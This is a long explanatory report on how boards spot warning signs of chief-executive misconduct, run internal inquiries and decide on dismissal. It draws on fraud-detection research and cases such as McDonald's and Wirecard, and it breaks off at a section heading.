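In data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. The median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times that from frauds by employees. Senior people can override controls and have fewer people checking their work. In a fifth of the executive cases, the investigators named poor "tone at the top" as the main weakness that let the fraud happen. The ACFE does not separate chief executives from other executives, and its durations exclude frauds that nobody detected.

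Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, who received 32% of such reports. This route works less well when the suspect is the chief executive, because each step up the chain brings the report closer to the accused, and any manager along the way can drop it. Investigators said that the board heard about the fraud after its discovery in 25% of cases and the audit committee in 13%, though many cases were too small to need a board's attention.

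Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months at those without one. Hotlines probably explain only part of the difference. About 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had one, compared with 24% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also far more likely to have internal auditors and other controls.

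### Whether rewards and protection bring people forward

Employees who speak up usually lose more than they gain. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers in the study of 216 cases hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The lawyer for James Bingham, a former assistant treasurer at Xerox, said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

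Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Three whistleblowers in the study whose suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Health care employees are more likely to qualify for a reward because the government pays for much of American health care. In that industry, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that the company did not reveal itself, compared with 14% in other industries.

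Dyck and colleagues checked whether other features of health care, such as heavier regulation or fewer layers of management between staff and executives, explained the gap in employee whistleblowing, but the gap remained. Weak lawsuits were no more common in health care, so the rewards for whistleblowers did not seem to attract false claims. The gap is statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only about seven employee whistleblowers among 17 health care cases.

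The three researchers suggested extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress did so for securities fraud in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. All the cases in the study predate that law.

The evidence on legal protection for whistleblowers is less encouraging but also weaker. Sarbanes-Oxley barred listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud, yet the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% after it passed. The researchers suggest that job protection does little for employees whose colleagues shun them or whose company goes bankrupt. But the auditors' share grew, which would have lowered the employees' share even if just as many employees had come forward, and the sample ends about two years after the law.

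### Misconduct that leaves no false accounts

The estimate that one fraud in three comes to light applies to false financial statements at large American companies around 2000. Most of the recent dismissals for misconduct involved something else, such as the hidden relationships at Nestlé and Kohl's. Nobody has measured what share of these other kinds of misconduct comes to light.

A hidden relationship could be harder to detect than false accounts, because short sellers can rarely see it and both people involved may want to keep it quiet. But colleagues can notice it without any training in accounting, and if the relationship ends, one of the two may no longer have a reason to stay silent.

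The #MeToo movement is the nearest thing to an Andersen experiment for personal misconduct, but the comparison is too loose to show what share of misconduct is usually detected. In 2018, exechange counted about three times the usual number of departures amid misconduct allegations. If all misconduct had come out that year, the usual detected share would be about 30%, close to the figure for accounting fraud. However, the movement also made boards readier to dismiss, some of the conduct was years old, and there was no unaffected group of companies to use as a comparison.

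Broken safety commitments may not come to light in the same ways as securities fraud. Many of the alleged securities frauds were not about accounting, and 43% of the 216 cases led to no restatement. In one, the Justice Department indicted the auction house Sotheby's for price fixing, and shareholders then sued because the company had not told them that its revenues depended on the scheme. Such cases come to light because an authority has the power to investigate the underlying offence. If an AI company skips a safety test that it had only promised to run, there may be no such authority and no fine from which to pay a whistleblower. The confidential channel that Sarbanes-Oxley requires is for complaints about accounting and auditing, not safety.

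When a company skips a test it committed to run, the people who would have run it know, so a broken commitment may have more witnesses than a false entry in the accounts. Whether they speak up depends on what they stand to lose. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, came forward over safety standards and appeared on the cover of Time magazine. He lost the trust of his co-workers and later said he would not do it again.

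When a chief executive lies to the board, the directors may be the only witnesses. They can discover the lie if an executive who knows the truth contacts them directly, or if they compare what the chief executive told each of them in private.

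## Warning signs before a dismissal and how much they tell

Before directors can prove misconduct, they may notice that profits are growing faster than cash, or that a colleague has resigned for no clear reason. How strongly such a sign suggests misconduct depends on how common hidden misconduct is and how much more often the sign appears at companies hiding it than at other companies.

Suppose that 10% of companies are hiding fraud, which is roughly what Dyck and colleagues estimated, and that a warning sign appears at 60% of those and at 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 companies, the sign would appear at 60 of the 100 that are hiding fraud and at 180 of the 900 honest ones. Of the 240 companies with the sign, 60, or 25%, would be hiding fraud. A director who sees the sign has good reason to worry, but the company is probably still honest.

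The chance of fraud depends on the ratio between the two rates, here three to one. A sign that appeared at 30% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones would also imply a 25% chance of fraud, though it would miss more of the frauds.

### Signs in the accounts

A company normally records a sale when it makes it, even if the customer pays months later. A chief executive can inflate profits by recording sales too early, which makes unpaid bills pile up in the accounts. Messod Beneish's *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999) combines eight measures of this kind into the M-score. Some detect distortions that manipulation leaves behind, and others detect conditions that might tempt a company to manipulate. According to the CFA Institute (2013), a professional body for investment analysts, the manipulators in his sample were typically growing fast, with worsening fundamentals and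 aggressive accounting.

| Input | What it compares | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receivables | Customers' unpaid bills as a share of sales, this year against last | 0.920 |
| Gross margin | Last year's margin against this year's | 0.528 |
| Asset quality | Share of assets that are neither current assets nor property and equipment, this year against last | 0.404 |
| Sales growth | This year's sales against last year's | 0.892 |
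| Depreciation | Last year's depreciation rate against this year's | 0.115 |
| Overheads | Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales, this year against last | −0.172 |
| Debt | Debt as a share of assets, this year against last | −0.327 |
| Accruals | Profit minus operating cash flow, as a share of assets | 4.679 |

To get the score, an analyst multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 4.84. The usual warning line is −1.78, and higher scores are more suspicious. If nothing has changed since last year and profit equals operating cash flow, the first seven inputs equal 1, the last equals 0 and the company scores −2.48. If instead sales grow by 30%, customers' unpaid bills rise by half relative to sales, and profit exceeds operating cash flow by 5% of assets, the score rises to −1.52, which is over the line. But an honest company that won several big customers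 late in the year could show the same pattern.

A score of −1.78 means a 3.8% probability of manipulation and a score of −1.49 means 6.8%, according to AnalystPrep's *Examination of the Quality of a Company’s Financial Reports*, a study guide for analysts. The company in the example would have a probability of about 6%. Acting at 3.8% makes sense only if missing a manipulator is about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for an investor, who loses little by selling shares in an honest company. It is much less likely to be true for a board considering a dismissal.

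Beneish's model identified about half of the manipulators before their manipulation became public. But false alarms can be very common. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied the score to 25,468 Greek companies in 2011–12, using a looser threshold of −2.2, and 33% of them scored above it. Even if a tenth of the companies had been manipulating their accounts and the score had caught every one, about 70% of those it flagged would have been innocent. Greece was also in a deep recession, which distorts the financial ratios used in the score, even at honest companies.

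Other accounting models err in the opposite direction. Researchers often estimate how much of a company's accruals, the part of profit not yet matched by cash, cannot be explained by its ordinary business. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* argues that these measures keep false alarms rare but miss more manipulators as a result. An audit committee can compensate by asking the finance chief to explain even mildly odd ratios, since asking takes little effort.

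### Speech on earnings calls

Executives of listed companies usually discuss their results with investors on a quarterly conference call. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) examined 29,663 transcripts of American calls from September 2003 to May 2007 for differences in how executives spoke when the company later had to correct the results under discussion. Of the study's four definitions of a deceptive call, the loosest covered 13.6% of the chief executives' calls, and the strictest, which required SEC enforcement action over the accounts, covered 1.6%, or 274 calls.

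Chief executives on deceptive calls referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", used more superlatives, such as "fantastic", and used fewer words expressing anxiety. In the SEC cases, an extra 29 superlatives in a speech of about 2,900 words was associated with 3.5 times the odds of deception. But the average chief executive used only 21 superlatives, so adding 29 would more than double the average. For a more ordinary difference of ten superlatives, the odds rise by about half.

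The researchers fitted their model to nine tenths of the calls and tested it on the rest, repeating this with many different splits. Under the strictest definition, given one deceptive and one truthful call picked at random, the model rated the deceptive one as more suspicious 63% of the time for chief executives and 67% for finance chiefs. Guessing would give 50%. The tenth of chief executives' calls that the model rated most suspicious included 25% of the deceptive calls and 10% of the truthful ones. Since truthful calls were far more common, only 3.9% of the calls in that tenth were deceptive.

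Even this modest performance may overstate how well the model detects lying. CBS News, citing an earlier draft, reported that about seven in ten companies with one deceptive call had others. This is partly because the researchers counted all four quarters as deceptive if a company corrected its annual accounts. The same executive's calls could also appear in both the training and test data, so the model may have learned to recognise individual speakers as well as signs of lying.

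The researchers cautioned that they could not be certain the executives knew the accounts were wrong (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). Companies also rehearse these calls, which makes lies harder to detect. Directors hear the chief executive in less rehearsed settings, but the researchers did not test boardroom speech.

### Private conduct and dishonesty at work

Some boards look into an executive's private life, on the theory that people who break rules outside work will also break them at work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, tested this with legal records of infractions that included drunk driving, drug offences, domestic violence, reckless behaviour and traffic violations.

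A study summarized by Ross (2015) started with 109 companies that began committing fraud between 1992 and 2004, all of which faced SEC enforcement. It paired each one with a company in the same industry that had looked equally likely to commit fraud, based on size, growth, debt and other features. Licensed private investigators supplied the executives' records from federal, state and county databases.

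The SEC was more likely to name chief executives and finance chiefs for fraud if they had a record. Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud* reports from a 2011 draft that fraud was about 120% more likely under a chief executive with a record. If, for example, a fifth of chief executives had a record and a tenth of all companies committed fraud, the rate would be about 18% under chief executives with a record and 8% under the others. Chief executives with clean records would still run about two thirds of the fraudulent companies.

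A chief executive's record did not predict fraud by other insiders or honest mistakes in the accounts, which suggests that its link to the executive's own fraud comes from the individual and not from a careless company. Davidson and colleagues found no evidence that executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were more likely to commit fraud themselves. But their companies had more fraud by other insiders and more honest accounting mistakes than other companies did, and the gap widened the longer these executives stayed. The researchers caution that their samples were small and included only misconduct that the authorities had detected and pursued.

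Cline, Walkling and Yore (2013), in *The Agency Costs of Managerial Indiscretions*, studied public accusations of dishonesty, substance abuse, sexual misconduct or violence in executives' private lives. The 2013 draft covers 301 observations, 103 of them about chief executives. The researchers did not try to establish guilt. One case in the final version was a 2012 report alleging that Yahoo's chief executive, Scott Thompson, had lied about having a computer science degree.

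*The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (Walkling, 2017) reports, from the final version of the study, that companies lost an average of 4.1% of their share value, or $226 million, when the accused was the chief executive. They also won fewer major new customers and formed fewer joint ventures. Investors evidently thought private lying mattered most, since the average loss in the 2013 draft was 3.7% for accusations of dishonesty, 2.2% for violence and 0.8% for sexual misconduct.

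Cline and colleagues also looked for misconduct at work. After an accusation against any executive, the chance of a shareholder class action in that year or the next two was 15% higher than usual, a rise from about 9.0% to 10.4%. Federal fraud enforcement was also more likely. At companies with an accused chief executive, unexplained accruals were higher by 4.9% of assets, close to the level that earlier research found at companies about to go public.

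Similarly, companies were more than twice as likely to have committed corporate infractions if leaked customer records showed that their chief executive or finance chief had paid to use Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. The sample had only 36 such chief executives and 38 finance chiefs.

These links have other possible explanations. An accusation depresses the share price, and law firms file suits after sharp falls, so the scandal itself could lead to some lawsuits without any new wrongdoing. Reporters and regulators may also look harder at a company whose chief executive has just been in the news. Neither accounts for the unexplained accruals, but those are a noisy measure that can also rise when a company is in difficulty. Cline and colleagues did check another explanation, that boards were exposing indiscretions to get rid of poor performers, and found no support for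 it.

Dishonesty in private life probably goes with dishonesty at work, and the evidence is strongest when the private conduct involved lying or breaking the law. But the link holds for groups and predicts little about any one person. Boards seem to treat it that way, since they removed the accused executive in only about a quarter of the cases, and removed those accused a second time at about the same rate.

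### Surprise departures

Directors who expect a scandal have a reason to leave before it breaks. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) tracked independent directors at 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010 and recorded 7,154 departures. Most were predictable, often because the director had reached retirement age. To identify the surprises, the study used each director's age, other jobs, attendance and the company's performance to estimate their chance of staying another year. It counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was above 75%, and about 30% of departures met this test.

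Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that, in the year after a surprise departure, companies were more likely to correct their accounts because of irregularities, to face a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, and to suffer an extreme fall in their share price. They found no such increase after expected departures.

To test whether losing a good director might itself have caused the trouble, the researchers looked at the deaths of 124 independent directors. A death also leaves an unexpected gap on the board, but not because the director foresaw trouble. Companies did no worse after these deaths, so directors more likely leave because they see trouble coming. With so few deaths, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

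Outsiders rarely learn why a director left, because directors generally do not give the true reason, according to earlier research that Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite. In a 2009 survey, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to do so said that personal liability and reputation were among their concerns. The remaining directors can telephone the person who left and ask, so a surprise departure is far more useful to them as a warning than it is to an investor.

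The exits of finance, legal and compliance chiefs should in principle be an even stronger warning to a board, because these officers see the company's records every day. A finance chief must personally certify a listed American company's accounts alongside the chief executive, so one who doubts the figures has a strong reason to leave. The evidence on how well such exits predict misconduct is less clear than it is for directors' exits. Finance chiefs also leave for better jobs, and some leave because they took part in the misconduct. The choice of replacement matters too, as Davidson and colleagues found some evidence that the rising risk of fraud under extravagant chief executives was associated with the appointment of equally extravagant finance chiefs.

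An American company must announce that its finance chief has left, but it generally does not have to announce that its compliance chief has. A board can require its committees to interview every departing officer without the chief executive present.

The table shows how often trouble followed each sign. The last column gives the same kind of measure as the three-to-one ratio in the opening example, and every value in it is below three to one.

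| Sign | Event measured | Usual rate | Rate with the sign | Times as likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance chief's speech in the most suspicious tenth | SEC enforcement over the accounts discussed | 1.7% | 4.7% | 2.7 |
| Chief executive's speech in the most suspicious tenth | SEC enforcement over the accounts discussed | 1.6% | 3.9% | 2.5 |
| Chief executive's legal record | Fraud | Matched sample | Matched sample | 2.2 |
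| Surprise director departure | Correction for irregularities within a year | 1.6% | about 2.0% | 1.3 |
| Surprise director departure | Class action within a year | 3.8% | about 4.7% | 1.2 |
| Private indiscretion by any executive | Class action that year or in the next two | 9.0% | 10.4% | 1.2 |

Some of the apparent false alarms were probably undetected frauds. If only a third of frauds are detected, the true fraud rates could be about three times as high, both with and without the warning sign. A flagged company would then be more likely to have committed fraud than the table shows, but the sign would not be any more useful for distinguishing it from other companies.

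### Signs that only directors can see

Outsiders can see the accounts, earnings calls, court records, press reports and most director departures, so researchers have studied these signs. Directors can also see signs that outsiders can't. A chief executive may give two directors different accounts of the same event, or tell one that another has already agreed. Board papers may arrive too late for anyone to read, or leave out figures that earlier papers included. Staff may seem unwilling to speak to directors in private.

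OpenAI's directors said they relied largely on signs of this kind in November 2023. The missing budgets at Market Basket were another such sign, though they suggested resistance to oversight rather than fraud.

There is little evidence on how often these signs appear under honest chief executives. The study of Israeli board minutes counted how often directors asked for more information, but it did not test whether their requests predicted misconduct. Boards therefore have to judge for themselves how much more common each sign is under dishonest chief executives. Late board papers are probably weak evidence, since disorganised and overworked executives also produce them. Contradictory accounts of a simple fact should be stronger evidence, because an honest person has less reason to give them, though one of the directors may have misheard.

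Directors can also check these signs with little effort. Two of them can compare notes after separate conversations, or one can ask the chief executive and the finance chief the same question on the same day. Notes written at the time are more reliable than memories, which can shift once directors suspect somebody.

### From a sign to an inquiry

A second sign helps if it is independent of the first. In the earlier example, 240 companies had the first sign, of which 60 were hiding fraud and 180 were honest. If a second sign also appeared at 60% of fraudulent companies and 20% of honest ones, it would appear at 36 of the 60 and 36 of the 180, so a company with both signs would have a 50% chance of hiding fraud. If directors looked for the second sign and did not find it, the chance would fall from 25% to 14%.

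Directors can easily mistake related warning signs for independent ones. Rapid growth raises a company's M-score and also gives an honest chief executive reason to say "fantastic" on an earnings call, so directors who give both signs full weight are largely counting the growth twice. If every company with the first sign also had the second, the second would add no information and the chance would stay at 25%.

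Whether a 25% chance of fraud justifies action depends on what the action costs. Suppose that an inquiry costs $2 million and uncovers half of all frauds, that a fraud left running costs $20 million, and that dismissing an honest chief executive also costs $20 million. With no warning signs, an inquiry would save an average of $1 million, less than it costs. With one, it would save an average of $2.5 million, so it is worth doing.

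On average, dismissing the chief executive at once would save $5 million but cost $15 million through mistaken dismissals. Even with two warning signs, when the chance of fraud is 50%, dismissal would only break even. This calculation holds only if the chief executive is responsible for any fraud, and someone else may be.

These figures are invented, and different ones can change the answer. If a hidden fraud would cost $100 million, immediate dismissal would produce a net gain of $10 million even when the chance of fraud is only 25%. An inquiry would gain slightly more, $10.5 million, and would spare the three in four chief executives who had done nothing wrong from dismissal.

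## How a board investigates its own chief executive

An inquiry is worthwhile only if it can uncover what a chief executive has hidden. This is hard because the company's lawyers, the staff who keep its records and most of the witnesses work for the person under suspicion. The usual procedure is largely designed to get round this problem. American law leaves most of the procedure to the board, although an outside auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must follow it up and will normally expect the company to investigate.

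### Who runs the inquiry

Most companies send employees' complaints to human resources or the legal department, which have trained staff to sort them. But the heads of those departments may be compromised. In December 2018 the audit committee at McDonald's received reports that the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had pulled an employee onto his lap at a party. According to *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, recommended keeping Fairhurst but taking away half his bonus, and the committee agreed. Companies can instead send complaints about top executives straight to the audit committee's chair, though that part-time director will then have to read some trivial ones.

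Whoever receives the complaint has to judge quickly how serious it is. Skadden's *Crisis in the C Suite* (2021) suggests asking whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, could be a crime, a regulatory violation, a breach of company policy or of the executive's contract, or a threat to the company's reputation. The board can answer these questions before it decides whether the allegation is true.

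The board then has to choose which directors will oversee the inquiry. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Recommended Practices for Companies and Their Counsel in Conducting Internal Investigations* (2020) favours a committee of independent directors, often the audit committee, with its own lawyers. Seyfarth, a law firm, advises at least two members and preferably three. Some boards set up a special committee because audit committee members can't spare the time.

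The whole board can instead run the investigation, so that every director who votes on the outcome knows the evidence. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises many boards, argued in 2010 that outside directors who had no part in the misconduct should keep control of the investigation themselves. A director quoted in Tapestry Networks' *The audit committee's role in special investigations* (2024) said that in a high-profile case "no one wanted to defer to others".

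A special committee can keep an investigation confidential more easily than the full board can, because the chief executive usually sits on the board and may have friends there. Confidentiality also protects the company's legal privilege, the right to keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. In 2007 a Delaware court ruled that a company had lost this right because its special committee had shared its findings with a board that included the directors under investigation.

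The committee then hires lawyers. The company's regular firm knows the business and can start at once, and government agencies have sometimes agreed that it was the best choice. But the firm depends on management for future work and may have advised on the matter in dispute, so prosecutors tend to distrust its findings. A speaker at a meeting reported by Tapestry Networks (2016) recommended choosing a firm for its independence, credibility with the government, expertise, temperament, and rapport with the committee. Independent lawyers can also be biased, and the College warns them against looking for wrongdoing to justify the cost of the inquiry.

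Lawyers disagree about how much the company's own legal department should do. The College says that management, usually including the general counsel's office, should not be in charge. In *Investigating the C-Suite*, Murphy and Hitchcock (2026) recommend that the outside firm lead the inquiry while in-house lawyers manage its scope, timing and reporting, because outsiders don't know where the records are or whom to ask. They add that outside firms have more than once proposed the most severe discipline, and that in-house lawyers who saw the proposal early gave the firm context that helped it reconsider the severity.

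Such a preview may correct a mistake, but it also lets someone who reports to the chief executive soften the findings. When the chief executive is accused, the College's rule is safer. In-house lawyers can still locate records and arrange interviews if they take instructions from the committee.

### What the investigators examine

The College advises the committee to give its lawyers a written list of specific allegations and to confirm in writing any expansion of the investigation. This limits the cost and protects the accused. The College quotes Robert Jackson, a former US attorney general, who warned that a prosecutor who picks the person first can usually find some offence to charge. But a complaint often describes only the one incident that somebody saw, so an investigation limited to it may miss other misconduct.

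Investigators can keep the list of allegations short and still search widely for evidence about them. If a chief executive admits to one hidden relationship and denies any others, checking the denial is part of investigating the admitted relationship, because the board needs to know whether it can trust the chief executive.

The committee must also secure the records before the chief executive can destroy them. A formal notice telling staff to keep documents prevents accidental deletion, but it also starts rumours. The committee can have technicians copy the email servers, backups and company devices before sending the notice. Murphy and Hitchcock describe several inquiries in which the chief executive's own assistant gathered the evidence, with the chief executive's support. An assistant can request documents without attracting attention, but this is a poor method if the chief executive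 may be dishonest. Murphy and Hitchcock themselves advise checking the assistant's loyalties.

The committee eventually has to tell the chief executive about the inquiry, because he or she is usually a key witness. If the complaint concerns harassment, the committee should not reveal who made it. Investigators who interview the chief executive early get an account before he or she knows what they have found. If they wait, they can show the chief executive documents and ask for an explanation. They can also do both, but the inquiry will take longer.

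At the start of each interview, the lawyers explain that they represent the company and not the witness. Murphy and Hitchcock expect witnesses to talk to colleagues even if they promise not to, so they suggest holding interviews close together or at the same time. In some of their cases, every witness in a country confirmed the misconduct, while in others every witness in a country claimed to remember nothing. Documents matter most when witnesses claim not to remember, because investigators can use them to ask about specific facts.

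### Leave, reports and disclosure

A chief executive who stays in office during the inquiry keeps authority over the witnesses. Putting the executive on leave removes that authority but usually makes the accusation public. Murphy and Hitchcock call leave an extreme but often necessary measure. They would consider it when the early evidence strongly suggests misconduct, when the allegation is harassment or discrimination, or when the executive is obstructing the inquiry. They say executives under investigation very commonly press witnesses to align their stories.

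In 2018, CBS's board hired two law firms, formed a three-member special committee and barred Leslie Moonves from any role in the inquiry into the allegations against him, TVWeek (2018) reported. But he remained chief executive until he resigned. Debbie Katz, a lawyer who specialises in sexual harassment, had said that CBS could not conduct a full investigation on those terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS’ board announces investigation into Chief Executive Leslie Moonves’ alleged misconduct* (2018).

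The College recommends frequent oral updates during an inquiry and sees "limited utility and great risk" in interim written reports. An interim report can be unfair to the accused if later evidence contradicts it, and opponents in a lawsuit may obtain it. They may also obtain a written final report, but that report gives absent and future directors, and a court, a record of what the board knew. Without one, a board can more easily misremember or misdescribe the findings. Some companies publish only a summary, as OpenAI did in 2024 after a law firm reviewed its board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

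The board must also decide what to tell the authorities. The Justice Department gives companies credit for cooperating if they disclose the relevant facts about the individuals involved. The College cautions that a company usually cannot tell in advance how much this will help. Several federal appeals courts have ruled that a company that gives privileged documents to the government loses the right to withhold them from private plaintiffs, even if the government promised to keep them confidential.

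### McDonald's in 2019 and 2020

In October 2019 McDonald's learned of an allegation that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, was having a relationship with an employee. Company rules forbade relationships between people in the same reporting line. The independent directors had outside lawyers investigate. The lawyers interviewed Easterbrook and the employee, and both described a consensual relationship that lasted a few weeks and consisted of text messages and video calls. The lawyers also asked Easterbrook whether he had had a sexual relationship with any other employee, and he said no.

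The lawyers asked him a broad enough question but checked his answer against very little evidence. McDonald's *Form 8-K* (2020), which includes the company's later lawsuit against him, says they searched the pictures, videos and text messages on his company phone and found nothing to contradict him. Shareholders alleged that they had not searched his devices at all. By both accounts, they did not search his email on the company's servers. At best, they relied on a phone that he had kept until they asked for it.

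The lawyers reported on October 26, eight days after the directors ordered the inquiry, and the directors decided to dismiss him. Dismissing him for cause would have spared the company his severance pay, but they expected him to sue if they did. The company said it would then have had to prove that a consensual, non-physical relationship amounted to "dishonesty, fraud, illegality or moral turpitude."

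That understates the board's options, because the severance plan also counted a serious or material breach of the company's conduct rules as cause, and the directors had already found that he had broken those rules. But most of the money was in share awards, which had their own terms. On November 1 the board approved a dismissal without cause and a package that the company valued at $47.5 million, $44 million of it in share awards. The board kept no formal minutes of its first two meetings on the matter, and the only record of them is a recap in the minutes of the third.

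In July 2020 an anonymous tip alleged that Easterbrook had had a sexual relationship with a second employee. This time investigators searched his email account on the servers. According to the company, they found dozens of explicit photographs and videos that he had sent to his personal account, including pictures of three employees. The company alleged that he had deleted the emails from his phone without realising that copies remained on the servers. It also said he had approved a stock grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of the three shortly after their first sexual encounter.

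McDonald's sued Easterbrook in August 2020. It could do so because the 2019 agreement did not release him from the company's claims, although it released the company from his. Easterbrook argued that McDonald's could not claim to have been fooled, since the evidence had been on its own servers. Slights (2021), in *McDonald’s Corporation v. Stephen J. Easterbrook*, ruled that he could raise this argument at trial but that it was no reason to dismiss the case. The judge also held that a general clause saying that the agreement replaced all earlier statements did not protect Easterbrook from a claim that he had lied to obtain it.

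The case never reached trial. Easterbrook returned shares and cash then worth over $105 million, according to the company's *McDonald’s successfully resolves lawsuit against Steve Easterbrook* (2021), and apologised for failing at times to uphold its values. He did not withdraw his allegation that the board had known about his conduct.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) then found that Easterbrook had misled investors by concealing the other relationships. It fined him $400,000 and barred him from serving as an officer or director of a listed company for five years. It also found that McDonald's should have disclosed that the board had chosen to treat the dismissal as without cause. It did not fine the company, citing its cooperation and its recovery of the money. Neither Easterbrook nor McDonald's admitted or denied the findings.

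Shareholders blamed the directors and Morgan Lewis, the law firm that had run the first inquiry. One shareholder alleged that the firm had "inexplicably failed" to check Easterbrook's emails, according to ABA Journal's *McDonald's investor suit alleges Morgan Lewis rushed probe of then-CEO*. A lawyer for McDonald's said the claim had no basis. Laster dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023, holding that the business judgment rule protected their decision and that the company's charter would have shielded them from damages even if their inquiry had been careless.

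The board removed Easterbrook within about two weeks of the first allegation, so the narrow inquiry did not keep an untrustworthy chief executive in office. But it led the board to pay him on false terms, a mistake that took more than two years to correct and that the company might never have discovered without the second tip. *McDonald's Clawback Suit Against Former CEO*, by the lawyers Spector, Bell and Gartland, concludes that boards should consider all the available evidence when a chief executive's integrity is in question. The server search is the obvious example, since it cost little compared with a $47.5 million package.

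### Wirecard

At Wirecard, a German payments company, the problem arose earlier in the process, over who controlled the inquiry. In 2018 lawyers in its Singapore office looked into suspected forged contracts and brought in an outside law firm. The Financial Times reported that Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, then took charge of the matter. When the newspaper published the allegations in January 2019, Wirecard denied them. In March it announced that the law firm's findings had no material effect on its accounts.

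In Germany, a supervisory board of non-executives appoints and dismisses a company's executives. Wirecard's supervisory board ordered a special audit from the accounting firm KPMG only in October 2019, after the Financial Times had published internal documents. KPMG was independent, but it could not obtain the records it needed. It reported in April 2020 that it could not verify whether a large part of Wirecard's sales from 2016 to 2018 had existed. Days earlier, the company had announced that the audit had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts.

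The chief executive, Markus Braun, stayed in office for another seven weeks. He resigned in June after the company's regular auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion in bank balances. Wirecard then said the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. Marsalek fled, and Braun denied the fraud charges at the trial that began in December 2022.

Wirecard's supervisory board first failed by leaving the Singapore allegations with management for months. It then kept Braun in office after an audit that neither cleared him nor proved wrongdoing. An honest company can usually show that its customers and cash exist, so the lack of proof for either should have made the board suspicious.

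### What research can show

Internal investigations are common. Michels (2010) wrote that nearly half of American public companies hired outside lawyers for at least one in 2008. According to an earlier edition of the American College of Trial Lawyers' guide, over 2,500 public companies had done so since 2001. These counts cover subjects ranging from foreign bribery to price fixing, and most of the cases probably did not concern the chief executive. They also don't include the outcomes.

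Researchers cannot easily measure how often inquiries clear chief executives. A company that finds no wrongdoing has little reason to announce the inquiry, and when investigators report orally, researchers have no document to read. Most published cases therefore ended in a departure or a scandal, and an estimate of the share of chief executives cleared would be far too low if it were based on them.

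Testing whether independence changes the result is harder still, because boards tend to use special committees and outside lawyers for the most serious accusations. Those inquiries would end in dismissal more often than inquiries run by management even if independence made no difference. A fair comparison would need similar accusations investigated in both ways, which researchers can rarely find because the files are confidential. The case for independence therefore rests on prosecutors' distrust of inquiries run by management and on failures such as Wirecard's.

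In individual cases, inquiries have lasted from days to months. The first one at McDonald's took eight days, and the second took less than a month from the tip to the decision to sue. At CBS, more than four months passed between the start of the inquiry and the decision to deny Moonves severance. KPMG's inquiry at Wirecard took six months. At Nvidia, an inquiry was still unfinished in November 2026, when the board accepted and then reversed Jensen Huang's resignation.

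## How boards decide between keeping and dismissing

When an inquiry ends, directors rarely have proof of everything they suspect. Even if its findings are clear, they still have to weigh the harm the chief executive might do by staying against what the company and the directors themselves expect to lose by changing leader.

### The sum behind the decision

A board that cares only about the company's value should dismiss the chief executive when

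chance of further harm × size of that harm > replacement cost

If the directors see a 30% chance that the chief executive will cause a further loss of $2 billion, the expected loss is $600 million. They should replace the chief executive if doing so would cost $500 million. If it would cost $5 billion, they should not, even if the $2 billion loss were certain.

When a board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, only future harm counts, because dismissal cannot undo past harm. Past misconduct still matters as evidence of what the person will do next, and it can make keeping them more expensive. In *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms*, Beneish, Marshall and Yang (2016) list three costs of keeping a chief executive after false accounting: higher legal bills, higher audit bills and a lost chance to show investors that the company has changed. They define the cost of replacement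 as the cost of finding and hiring a manager who is at least as able.

Directors can also damage their own later careers by forcing out an underperforming chief executive, according to research reported by Hinks (2025) in *Sacking a CEO can ‘harm a board director’s career’*. Marshall, whose earlier work Beneish and colleagues cite, found that directors who dissented ended up with fewer board seats. A director who fears such damage will act as if the replacement cost were higher than it is for shareholders.

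Star chief executives cost the most to replace. Replacing Jensen Huang at Nvidia, for example, could be very expensive. If investors believe that a founder accounts for 5% of the value of a $100 billion company, losing the founder costs $5 billion. Replacing a competent manager who has a capable deputy might cost $50 million. If keeping either one risked a $2 billion loss, the directors should dismiss the manager once the chance of that loss passed 2.5%, but should keep the founder even if the loss were certain. Dismissing the founder would make sense only if the possible harm grew with the company. A 30% chance of losing $20 billion would outweigh the $5 billion cost of losing the founder.

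Boards also have options short of dismissal, such as cutting a bonus, appointing a separate chair or checking more of the chief executive's work. If closer supervision would reduce the chance of a $2 billion loss from 30% to 10%, dismissal would save only another $200 million on average. At a replacement cost of $500 million, the board should keep the chief executive and supervise. However, supervision works badly on someone who deceives the supervisors, so directors who have caught the chief executive lying to them should not expect it to reduce the risk much.

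### What the sum leaves out

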